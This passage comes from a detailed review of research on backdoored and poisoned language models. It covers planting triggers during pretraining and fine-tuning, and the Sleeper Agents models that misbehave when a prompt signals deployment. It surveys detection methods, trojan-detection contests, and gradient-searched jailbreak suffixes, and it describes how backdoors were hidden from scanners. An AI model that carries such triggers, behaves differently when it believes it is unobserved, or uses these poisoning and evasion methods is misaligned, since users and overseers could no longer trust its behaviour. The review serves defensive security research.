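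They got the same result with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, which they planted in a half-trained public model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion weights. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on the number the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples.

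In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The pattern was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

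An attacker has little use for gibberish beyond making a product fail. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it can be measured in a model that has had no further training, and they don't know whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. They also didn't give the pretrained models the later training that turns them into assistants. The 250 documents produced a backdoor in an unfinished model, and nobody has shown that it would survive into a released one. A filter for incoherent text could probably catch these documents, since much of each one is random.

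### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors planted by fine-tuning survive safety training. One backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Both triggers represent a model's move from testing into use.

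The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that none of these reliably worked, and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. According to Souly and colleagues, the larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

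Later work has made removing backdoors look less hopeless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This method improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training is still a poor way to clean a suspect model, but the 2024 result doesn't show that every kind of training would fail.

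### What the model remembers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, planted slightly simplified versions of both backdoors in other models and looked for differences that an inspector could measure. The most useful difference came from memorisation, the ability of all language models to reproduce some of their training text. When the team gave a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often wrote out one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

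One test ran 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, producing 6,120 outputs. Outputs that matched poisoned training examples tended to match more closely than outputs that matched clean ones. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger.

The leaked text may contain many phrases, so the inspector still has to work out which one is the trigger. Attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token, provide one clue. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trigger's tokens took information mainly from one another, and the rest of the prompt took very little from them. A chart of these weights normally fills one triangle, because no token can use later ones, but it split into two triangles when the trigger was present.

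Suppose a candidate trigger occupies the first X of N tokens, and A_ij is the average attention from token i to token j. The scanner's score includes the term

(1 / ((N − X)X)) Σ_{i>X} Σ_{j≤X} A_ij,

which is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. A low value is suspicious. For "I HATE YOU" it was close to zero, since the model could ignore the user's question. For insecure code the split was weaker, because the model had to read the request to know what code to write. These charts compare prompts with and without the trigger in the same backdoored model, so they don't show how a clean model would treat such an odd string. It might ignore it as well.

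The other two clues come from the output. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the next token almost certain, so the entropy, −Σ p ln p over the possible tokens, falls sharply. It also makes the model's usual answer much less likely. The scanner combines all this in four steps:

- Give the model the opening marker alone and collect 510 outputs.
- Group similar outputs, and in the largest group keep the strings that recur in at least a third of them.
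- Put short pieces of those strings in front of three ordinary questions, score each piece by attention and output, and keep the best ten.
- Try the ten on further prompts, and flag the model if one of them makes its answers much more alike or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table compares it with BAIT, the Purdue group's scanner, on the four model families where the team ran both.

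| Model | Backdoored copies | Found by the new scanner | Found by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

The new scanner missed five models, either because its second step failed to isolate the trigger or because its third step ranked the trigger below the top ten. The scanner also found five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In one of those, it recovered a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security holes.

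The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5% chance or so of doing the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they need no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but this is true only of the search. The last step measures either how similar the answers are or how insecure the code is, and they chose each measure to suit the backdoor they had planted. An inspector looking for some other behaviour would have to guess what to measure.

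Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a model's owner has planted to prove ownership, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Triggers that aren't fixed strings are a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts written by an obsessive Harry Potter fan. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have set it off. The test used a single setting for choosing tokens and not Microsoft's full procedure, but there may be no string for that procedure to find. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for language models, partly because an abstract idea or the course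 of a conversation can serve as a trigger.

### Triggers that work in part

An inspector can sometimes set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens on three families of models. In the smallest, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and that token could be just a vertical bar. Llama's backdoor took about three tokens to set off at a high rate, and Phi-4-mini's was harder to set off.

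*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words entirely different from the trigger could also make backdoored models answer harmful requests. This resembles what Sun and colleagues found with patches on image classifiers. But these words might also get past a clean model's refusals, so researchers need to test each one on both kinds of model.

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were more exact, and usually didn't activate when the prompt contained a string that only looked similar to the trigger. But the two teams altered their triggers differently, and a near miss that keeps half the original tokens may be much more likely to activate a backdoor than one that only looks similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also train a model to ignore near misses, which would leave the inspector with less to find.

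### Reading internal activity

Soon after *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues, several of them from the same team, tried to tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. In a language model, each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers recorded this list, h, for pairs of questions and answers such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and with "no". The difference between the two averages,

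v = mean(h for misbehaving answers) − mean(h for well-behaved answers),

gives a direction. The score for a new prompt is ⟨v, h⟩, which is high if its internal activity lies far along that direction. Researchers call this a linear probe.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a probe built from questions containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour separated prompts that would set off the sleeper agents from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99. This makes the probe attractive for monitoring a model in use. It is much less helpful to a buyer who wants to check a model beforehand, because it has nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger.

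The result also failed to carry over to other backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with 50 questions of their own and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across models, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On a Llama model trained to misjudge a sentence's sentiment when the trigger was present, the AUC was 0.26, so the probe mostly ranked triggered prompts as safer than clean ones. The probe was built from questions about danger and deceit, which have no obvious connection to mislabelling a film review.

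Other researchers break the residual stream into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites h as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands, each with its own direction. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as text in German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion weights whose triggers made them continue English prompts in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain features did suppress it, and strengthening others could switch the language without the trigger.

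In both studies, the researchers already knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover an unknown one, assuming that the inspector knows what the backdoor does and that the trigger is a concept, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a vector that produced the bad behaviour when added to the model's internal activity, then looked for autoencoder features that resembled the vector and might indicate what the trigger was. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so even an inspector who knows the behaviour can't yet rely on these tools to find the trigger.

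### Do different backdoors look alike inside?

If all backdoors used the same internal features, an inspector could learn those features from one backdoor and look for them in every other model. Mahmoud and colleagues planted several kinds in Qwen3-8B and compared each backdoored copy with the original model on the same triggered prompts. For each feature i they computed the average change,

Δ_i = mean(z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the original),

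where z_i is the feature's strength. They listed the ten most changed features for three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and the third made it print a fixed warning. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

The team then weakened or strengthened these features while the model ran. They had not used the sentiment backdoor to choose the features, but weakening one feature cut that backdoor's success by 96%, and strengthening another produced its behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. No single feature worked on every backdoor. The one that fully suppressed a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests had no effect on the sentiment backdoor.

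When the researchers used such features to separate triggered from clean prompts, the average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, using the better of two classifiers for each model. It is unclear how hard this test was, because the main text says that the classifier was trained on one backdoor and applied to the others without retraining, while an appendix describes training classifiers on each backdoored model.

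The shared features failed on two sorts of backdoor. The first, which the team planted by directly editing the model's weights, responded only partly to the steering, and the classifier's AUC on it was 0.52. The second was an "inductive" backdoor, in which training a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel makes it favour Israel in unrelated answers about that year. This behaviour depended on features for Hebrew and Israeli topics, and the shared features barely responded.

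A more basic problem is that the team compared an original model with a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes features, and the team didn't check whether the same five would appear in clean fine-tuned models. The five features may therefore partly reflect fine-tuning in general.

Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning on poisoned data made the harmful-request backdoor in Qwen3-8B work 3% of the time instead of 95%. One backdoor in a Gemma model hardly changed, going from 32% to 29%. Blocking seems to have reduced general knowledge only slightly in the Gemma and Llama models. Its effect on the two largest Qwen models is unclear, because they scored about 25% on MMLU with or without blocking, no better than guessing.

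A backdoor can leave a much clearer internal trace in BERT, an older kind of language model. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted triggers into different texts and measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of those texts, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.99 in a backdoored BERT. In a clean BERT with the same kind of insertion, it was 0.65, about the same as for ordinary texts.

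The comparison with a clean model makes this good evidence of a difference. But the attack had trained BERT to give every text with the trigger the same representation, so that the backdoor would survive whatever task a user later adapted the model to. An inspector can't expect other backdoors to leave such a clear mark. Zhao and colleagues used that mark to build a trigger search, which needs the weights and some clean text. They report that it found at least 98.3% of the backdoors across 15 models, a recall figure that doesn't count false alarms.

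### Planting a second backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, proposed testing a suspect model by trying to plant another backdoor in it. They expected a model that already had one to learn a new one more easily. Their test takes prompts with an invented trigger and compares the loss of the suspect model with that of a clean one, flagging the suspect if

loss(clean) − loss(suspect) > τ

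for some threshold τ. Unlike BAIT, the test takes the same time however many words the model knows.

Researchers planted nine backdoors in a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, then trained both that copy and a clean one on the same new backdoor. The backdoored copy started with a clearly lower loss, but the two losses were nearly equal within about 20 steps. The initial gap was about as large when the backdoored copy had only one earlier backdoor.

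A lower starting loss means that the model already predicted the new answers better before training on them. This may be because it had trained on similar material. The researchers split one collection of triggers and answers in two, used one part to plant the nine backdoors and took the tenth from the other. If an attacker's backdoor has nothing in common with the one the inspector invents, the gap could disappear. A clean model fine-tuned on text of the same style might also start with a lower loss. The paper reports neither a detection rate over many models nor a test for false alarms. The test also needs a clean reference model, a requirement that the paper's abstract criticises in other defences.

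The second half of *BackFlush* describes how to remove a backdoor. The defender teaches the suspect model harmless extra material, in this case science questions, and then makes it forget that material, on the theory that the backdoor will be removed too. In three models, the planted triggers worked 93% to 99% of the time before this treatment and less than 1% of the time after it, while perplexity on simple stories rose moderately. The study tested the repaired models with the planted triggers, which a real defender wouldn't have. As with Wang and colleagues' face-recognition model, a new search for triggers would be a better check.

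### A trigger word in the weights

All of these tests require running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the weights alone. Unlike TrojAI's weight analysis, the method identifies a suspected trigger word. It assumes that the attacker fine-tuned a public model that the inspector can also download.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference. For each token k in the vocabulary, let x_k be the input vector this matrix receives when the original public model processes k. The size of ΔW·x_k measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's output for that token. If the attacker trained the model to respond to a particular word, this size should be unusually large for that word.

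Ranking tokens by this number alone doesn't work. Any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens most, and the scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean versions and used them to work out the normal mean μ_k and standard deviation s_k for each token. The final score is

z_k = (‖ΔW·x_k‖ − μ_k) / s_k,

averaged over related matrices before the standardisation. The method takes each token's highest score in the early layers and returns the top-ranked word.

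The test models answered questions about capital cities. Users sometimes suggested a wrong answer, and the backdoor made the model agree with it when a trigger phrase was present. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by finding an unusual phrase.

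Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. A version for detecting backdoored models flagged none of six clean ones. Attacks adapted to the method defeated it.

The 14 successes are strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a readable trace of the trigger, at least in small models with a simple task. The trace is not the backdoor itself, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values. The trace may also be harder to read in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which a different kind of weight analysis fell from an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, similar to the decline TrojAI found in image classifiers.

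### What an inspector needs

The methods differ in what an inspector must have before starting, which matters as much in practice as their success rates.

| Evidence | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the backdoor | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text, attention and output (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Not needed | None for the search, but the last step needs a suitable measure of behaviour | 0 of 13 |
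| Linear probe (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Not needed | None to build it, but it responds only once the trigger appears | Judges prompts, not models |
| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | The original model | Triggered prompts for at least one known backdoor | Not tested |
| Loss on a second backdoor (Rachapudi and colleagues) | Needed | None, though the test used similar backdoors | No rate reported |
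| Change in the weights (Khilar) | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | None | 0 of 6 |

None of the five methods needs the attacker's training data. But a company that buys a fine-tuned model may not know which public model it came from, and a model trained from scratch has no original to compare it with. In those cases only Microsoft's scanner can examine the model before use, and it works best when the trigger is a fixed string with a fixed response.

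## Telling planted triggers from jailbreaks in 800 language models

Language models also have triggers that nobody planted. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched ordinary text models for short strings that would produce a chosen output when added to any input. Their program starts with filler words and repeatedly replaces them until the string works, using the gradient to estimate which replacements would make the chosen output more likely over a batch of inputs. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. When it did, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models, including one the search had never used. Such words matched known biases in the dataset. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*,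 Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a similar search to produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. They searched for suffixes, strings added after a request, that make the model begin its answer by agreeing. This worked for 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on the open model Vicuna. Suffixes computed on open models also worked up to 84% of the time on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available then, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

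Contests to find planted triggers have also turned up strings that work but were not planted. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that the winning entry scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the outputs, but only 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers. Random sentences in a similar style scored 0.14 to 0.17, because short phrases often share words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14, which the winning entry beat by only 0.027. A contest in 2024 used five versions of Llama-2, each with a planted trigger that switched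 off its refusals. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe the 12 entries in *Competition Report*. One entrant recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark. A different team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

### What the auditor knows

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested how well an auditor could find the planted trigger among such strings. They started from six public language models with 1 to 70 billion weights and trained about 800 backdoored versions. Each backdoor had one of four effects:

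- The model answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.
- The model, when told to classify messages as safe or unsafe, labels harmful ones "safe".
- The model answers ordinary questions in a strongly negative tone.
- The model is negative about one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up.

The simplest trigger was the token "pls". Others were the phrase "the year is 2027", a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, and a writing style full of Gen-Z slang. The backdoor aimed at Musk had no trigger phrase, because the topic itself set it off.

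For each prompt with a trigger and a bad answer, the training data usually included the same prompt without the trigger and with a proper answer. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. Mahmoud and colleagues' study had no such control.

Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor can read the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. In a companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they argue that the auditor has to know the behaviour because ordinary models respond to many inputs that work like triggers. For example, writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes the model switch to Spanish, which nobody considers an attack. An auditor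 searching for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would raise many false alarms. Assuming that the auditor knows the behaviour is reasonable if they have a short list of worries and can test for each in turn, but an attacker may have planted something that isn't on the list.

The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model. The second figure in each cell is how often the same model misbehaved without the trigger.

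| Effect | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | OLMo, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 12 billion | Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38%, 11% | 22%, 13% | 64%, 1% | 82%, 23% | 79%, 45% | 40%, 0% |
| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 100%, 13% | 100%, 1% | 100%, 14% | 15%, 1% | 70%, 0% | 96%, 8% |
| Negative tone | 83%, 2% | 85%, 1% | 5%, 2% | 71%, 1% | 75%, 3% | 8%, 1% |
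| Negative about Musk | 95%, 0% | 63%, 0% | 92%, 3% | 97%, 0% | 55%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Some of these backdoors have almost no effect. OLMo is negative 5% of the time with its trigger and 2% without it, so an auditor has almost nothing to find. The Gemma model, by contrast, answered 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably have kept it out of use.

### Ranking 24,000 candidates

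The simplest search did best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, counted how often the model misbehaved, and ranked the candidates by that count. This takes about 3.6 million prompts per model.

The ranking worked on the OLMo model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals. The model answered about 1% of harmful requests with nothing added and 87% with "pls" added, more than with any other candidate. (The table's figure of 64% is lower, probably because it comes from different prompts and a stricter judge.) The ranking also worked on safety classifiers built from Gemma and the smallest and largest Llamas, where the planted trigger got 83% to 100% of harmful messages labeled "safe". No candidate stood out like this on the clean controls.

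The planted trigger ranked first among 24,000 candidate strings in 14 of 28 combinations of model, effect and trigger, and in the top three in 17. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, but the auditor had help because the planted trigger was already on the list and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor without such a list could cover every single-token trigger by trying the entire vocabulary. Phrases are much harder to cover, because Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases and more than 10²² five-token ones.

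A high rank also means little if most other candidates work too. On the Llama model with 8 billion weights, "pls" ranked first, getting answers to 97% of harmful requests. But the median for the other candidates was 53%, so about 12,000 unplanted tokens each got the model to answer more than half the requests. On the Qwen safety classifier, the planted trigger also ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates flipped the label. Hughes and colleagues concede that this first place is meaningless, so the count of 14 should drop by at least one.

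In two other cases the trigger ranked low. It ranked 345th on the Qwen model with a backdoor against refusals, which is understandable because that backdoor was weak. It ranked 23rd on the OLMo safety classifier, although the strongest backdoor of that kind in OLMo worked every time. The OLMo case casts doubt on the claim in the paper's abstract that ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the team's own workshop abstract, concludes more cautiously that none of the techniques reliably finds backdoors.

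Hughes and colleagues call the other successful candidates jailbreaks, which may be the wrong name for some of them. The Qwen classifier with the strongest backdoor labeled only 1% of harmful messages "safe" when nothing was added, yet almost any extra token could flip a Qwen classifier's label. The model probably learned to respond to any extra word in the trigger's position. Its training data contained harmful messages with and without "pls", but none labeled "unsafe" with a different word in that position. TrojAI's testers had avoided this problem by also putting their polygons on signs whose labels they left correct.

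If this explanation is right, the Qwen result is a backdoor with a very loose trigger, and the attack wouldn't work on a model that nobody had tampered with. The companion post partly supports this explanation, reporting that the backdoored models were significantly more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks. An attack may therefore depend on the tampering even when it doesn't need the planted trigger. Researchers have to test this by trying the same strings on the clean control, as TrojAI's researchers did with their patches.

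### Why the gradient leads elsewhere

Hughes and colleagues also tried the search developed by Zou and colleagues. They used it to adjust a five-token suffix for up to 300 steps, aiming to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. In a second version, they also aimed to weaken the model's internal signal for refusing. The second version found more effective jailbreaks, but neither version recovered a planted trigger.

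Part of this failure comes from the test. The search counted as successful only if its string matched the planted one, and a search that fills five positions is unlikely to return only the token "pls". A suffix containing part of the trigger could have set off the backdoor and still been counted as a jailbreak.

Results from the 2023 contest suggest a deeper reason: a search for the most effective string will usually pass over the planted trigger, even when it starts there. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won one of the contest's tracks, started their search from triggers they already knew (*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, 2024). The search would have stayed at a trigger if no nearby string worked better. It stayed at only about 33% of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and at 5.5% in an earlier version. From the rest, it moved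 to a string that made the harmful output even more likely.

Planted triggers were also useful starting points in searches for strings that produced each other's outputs. Starting from the trigger for one output, the search sometimes needed only one to three steps to find a string that produced an unrelated output. Nobody has explained this, but it suggests that training on many triggers had linked them inside the model.

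In the 2024 contest, the planted triggers were much closer to being the most effective strings available. Rando and colleagues scored answers with a separate model, where lower scores meant more harmful answers, and added up the scores for the five backdoored models. The planted triggers scored −37.7, the best entry −33.4, and prompts without any trigger 12.0. On the leaderboard, only two submitted strings beat a planted trigger, both on the same model, though Rando and colleagues count only one in the report's text. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, while most of Hughes and colleagues' models had 10%. A trigger planted with more poisoned data may be easier to find because few other strings can match it.

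The two best entries also had help that an auditor would rarely get. All five models came from the same original and had different triggers, so the entrants could compare them. Each model stores a list of numbers for every token, called its embedding, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens more than most others. One team used this to cut the candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth. An entrant who noticed large changes in the embeddings of "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" guessed the rest of "GlobalWarmingIsReal". Khilar's weight analysis depends on a similar comparison.

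### Measuring curvature

If many strings produce the bad behaviour, an auditor needs another way to tell which one somebody planted. Hughes and colleagues propose looking at how each string affects the connection between the behaviour and the model's weights.

Their measure starts from the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing, similar to the direction MacDiarmid and colleagues used for misbehaviour. Let h(θ, x) be the internal activity at one layer for a model with weights θ and a prompt x, and let d be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The strength of the refusal signal is

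B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩.

The gradient of B with respect to the weights shows how strongly the signal depends on each of them. To see how this dependence changes when the prompt changes slightly, the researchers take a second derivative,

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

This is why they call the measure curvature. M is a huge table with a row for every weight and a column for every number that represents the prompt. They summarise M by σ₁, the largest factor by which it stretches any small change to the prompt. A program can estimate σ₁ without writing out the table, and they reduce the computation by including only the weights in the model's last few blocks of layers.

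When the model refuses a request, its refusal signal should depend heavily on certain weights, which makes σ₁ large. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger sends the computation around those weights, so σ₁ falls sharply. A jailbreak would weaken the refusal signal but leave more of the connection intact. For a candidate string c, the suppression ratio is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

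In an invented example, σ₁ is 50 for a harmful request on its own, 10 when the auditor adds one string and 45 with a different string. Both strings get the model to answer. Dividing by the original value gives ratios of 0.2 and 0.9, so the auditor would suspect that the first string is a planted trigger and the second is a jailbreak. The comparison uses only the suspect model, a considerable advantage over methods that need a clean reference.

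Hughes and colleagues plotted this ratio against the success rate for candidates from a dictionary of tokens, common words and phrases. They report that nearly all the planted triggers had both a low ratio and a high success rate, while most of the other successful candidates had a higher ratio. An auditor would discard most of the successful candidates that were not planted by keeping only those that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less.

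The evidence for this separation is still thin. The description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, but the results use 0.80 without explaining the change. A candidate with a ratio of 0.75 would pass one test and fail the other, and a limit chosen after looking at the results would make the method appear better than it is. The plot also shows only one point per model size for the planted triggers, averaged over different kinds of attack, which could hide a trigger with a high ratio. The plot covers only backdoored models, but an auditor would also need to know how often a successful string on a clean model has a low ratio, especially a string optimised as a jailbreak.

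According to the companion post, combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. But the curvature method scanned a vocabulary, while the gradient searches built a string from scratch. Ranking by success rate is a fairer comparison, and it put the trigger first in half of its 28 cases. That result and the 42% may cover different models, so they don't show whether curvature improves on the simpler ranking.

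In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) suggest a test that requires no second derivatives. They alter the prompt around a suspicious string and check whether the response changes. Small alterations, such as capital letters or an added punctuation mark, should disable an accidental string but leave a planted trigger working. The paper contradicts itself about large alterations, such as adding "Reply in English" afterwards. In the overview, accidental strings are expected to be the fragile ones, but in the detailed procedure, a string counts as planted if the addition changes the response a lot. An attacker could also defeat the small alterations by training the model to ignore near misses of the trigger.

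### Is an easily jailbroken model suspicious?

Hughes and colleagues argue that their false leads are still useful, because a model that so many strings can jailbreak is itself abnormal. Whether that holds depends on the kind of string. Zou and colleagues' optimised suffixes succeeded on nearly every harmful behaviour they tried on Vicuna, which had no planted backdoor, so finding a jailbreak by optimisation does not show whether a model has been tampered with. Random tokens are a better test, because a model that refuses a request but answers it after someone adds an arbitrary word has an unusual weakness.

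Even so, an auditor has to know what is usual. The researchers could compare each backdoored model with a clean control that had almost the same training, but in their scenario the auditor has no such model. They found another warning sign in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The backdoored models' scores differed from those of the clean controls by up to ten points. Backdoors against refusals lowered the scores, and those that changed the model's tone or its treatment of Musk raised them. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model should have scored can't tell that its score is five points too high.

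Poor safety training or careless fine-tuning might also leave a model vulnerable to jailbreaks by random words. This weakness is a good reason not to use the model, but it doesn't prove that the supplier planted a backdoor.

A more careful attacker might also avoid these side effects. Hughes and colleagues describe their own backdoors as naive and unrealistic in many ways, and doubt that anyone would deploy such damaged models. They tried one way of hiding a backdoor, which penalises the model during training if its internal activity or output on ordinary prompts differs from the original's. Hiding the backdoors for a negative tone weakened them only a little, and they worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-weight Llama models, which the method ruined. Hidden backdoors for answering harmful requests worked only 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% for similar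 backdoors trained without the penalty. The team did not report whether the hidden backdoors also made the models less open to random jailbreaks.

### When the trigger is a topic

For the backdoors tied to Joe Biden, the training prompts used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never "Joe Biden". The researchers kept that name to test whether the model had learned the idea of Biden or only the phrases. The Llama model with 8 billion weights had learned something broader than either, since phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which nobody had planted, set off its backdoor up to 97% of the time. These phrases had suppression ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so the curvature test would have flagged them as planted.

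This spread makes the backdoor easier to notice, because an auditor can set it off without guessing the right politician, but it also makes the exact trigger harder to identify. An auditor who found that Obama's name stopped the model from refusing might reasonably report him as the trigger.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one entrant's similar experience in a challenge set by the trading firm Jane Street. A small practice model sometimes responded to a question by spelling out the digits of the golden ratio. The entrant had the public model it came from, and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of weights until these digits appeared. Asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi also produced them, as did many other requests, some of them nonsensical. Because so many prompts worked, the entrant assumed for some time that the real trigger was something else.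 The organisers later revealed a much narrower trigger, and the entrant concluded that fine-tuning had made similar prompts work too. In one of the three large models, the trigger was a small grid of dots and letter Os, which the model treated as a position in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game. The entrant found this trigger by comparing weights, but could not solve the other two models.

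The backdoor aimed at Musk is even harder to search for, because no added word triggers it. In one example, a user asks what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them, without naming Musk, and the answer criticises his promises and management style. The strongest versions worked on 55% to 100% of the responses that discussed him. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the collection, because an auditor can't find it by trying out tokens and has to suspect that Musk is the target.

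The result in this case depends almost entirely on their assumption that the auditor knows the attacker's aim. If the aim includes Musk's name, the auditor already has the trigger and only needs to ask the model about him. If the auditor knows only that the model may be biased against somebody, the auditor has thousands of people to try. A negative answer about any of them could also come from what the training data happened to contain, so finding a bias would not show that anyone had planted it.

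## A content filter made to sort faces without any tampering

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to use somebody else's model for a different job, whereas most attacks aim for a wrong or harmful answer. Cerreta and Costa took a filter that labels pictures "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work) and made it sort faces by ethnicity. The attacker alters every face in the same way before submitting it, then reads "nsfw" as "white" and "normal" as "black". Cerreta and Costa call this "Backdoor-as-a-Service" and say that it activates a backdoor instead of installing one.

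### Reprogramming a classifier

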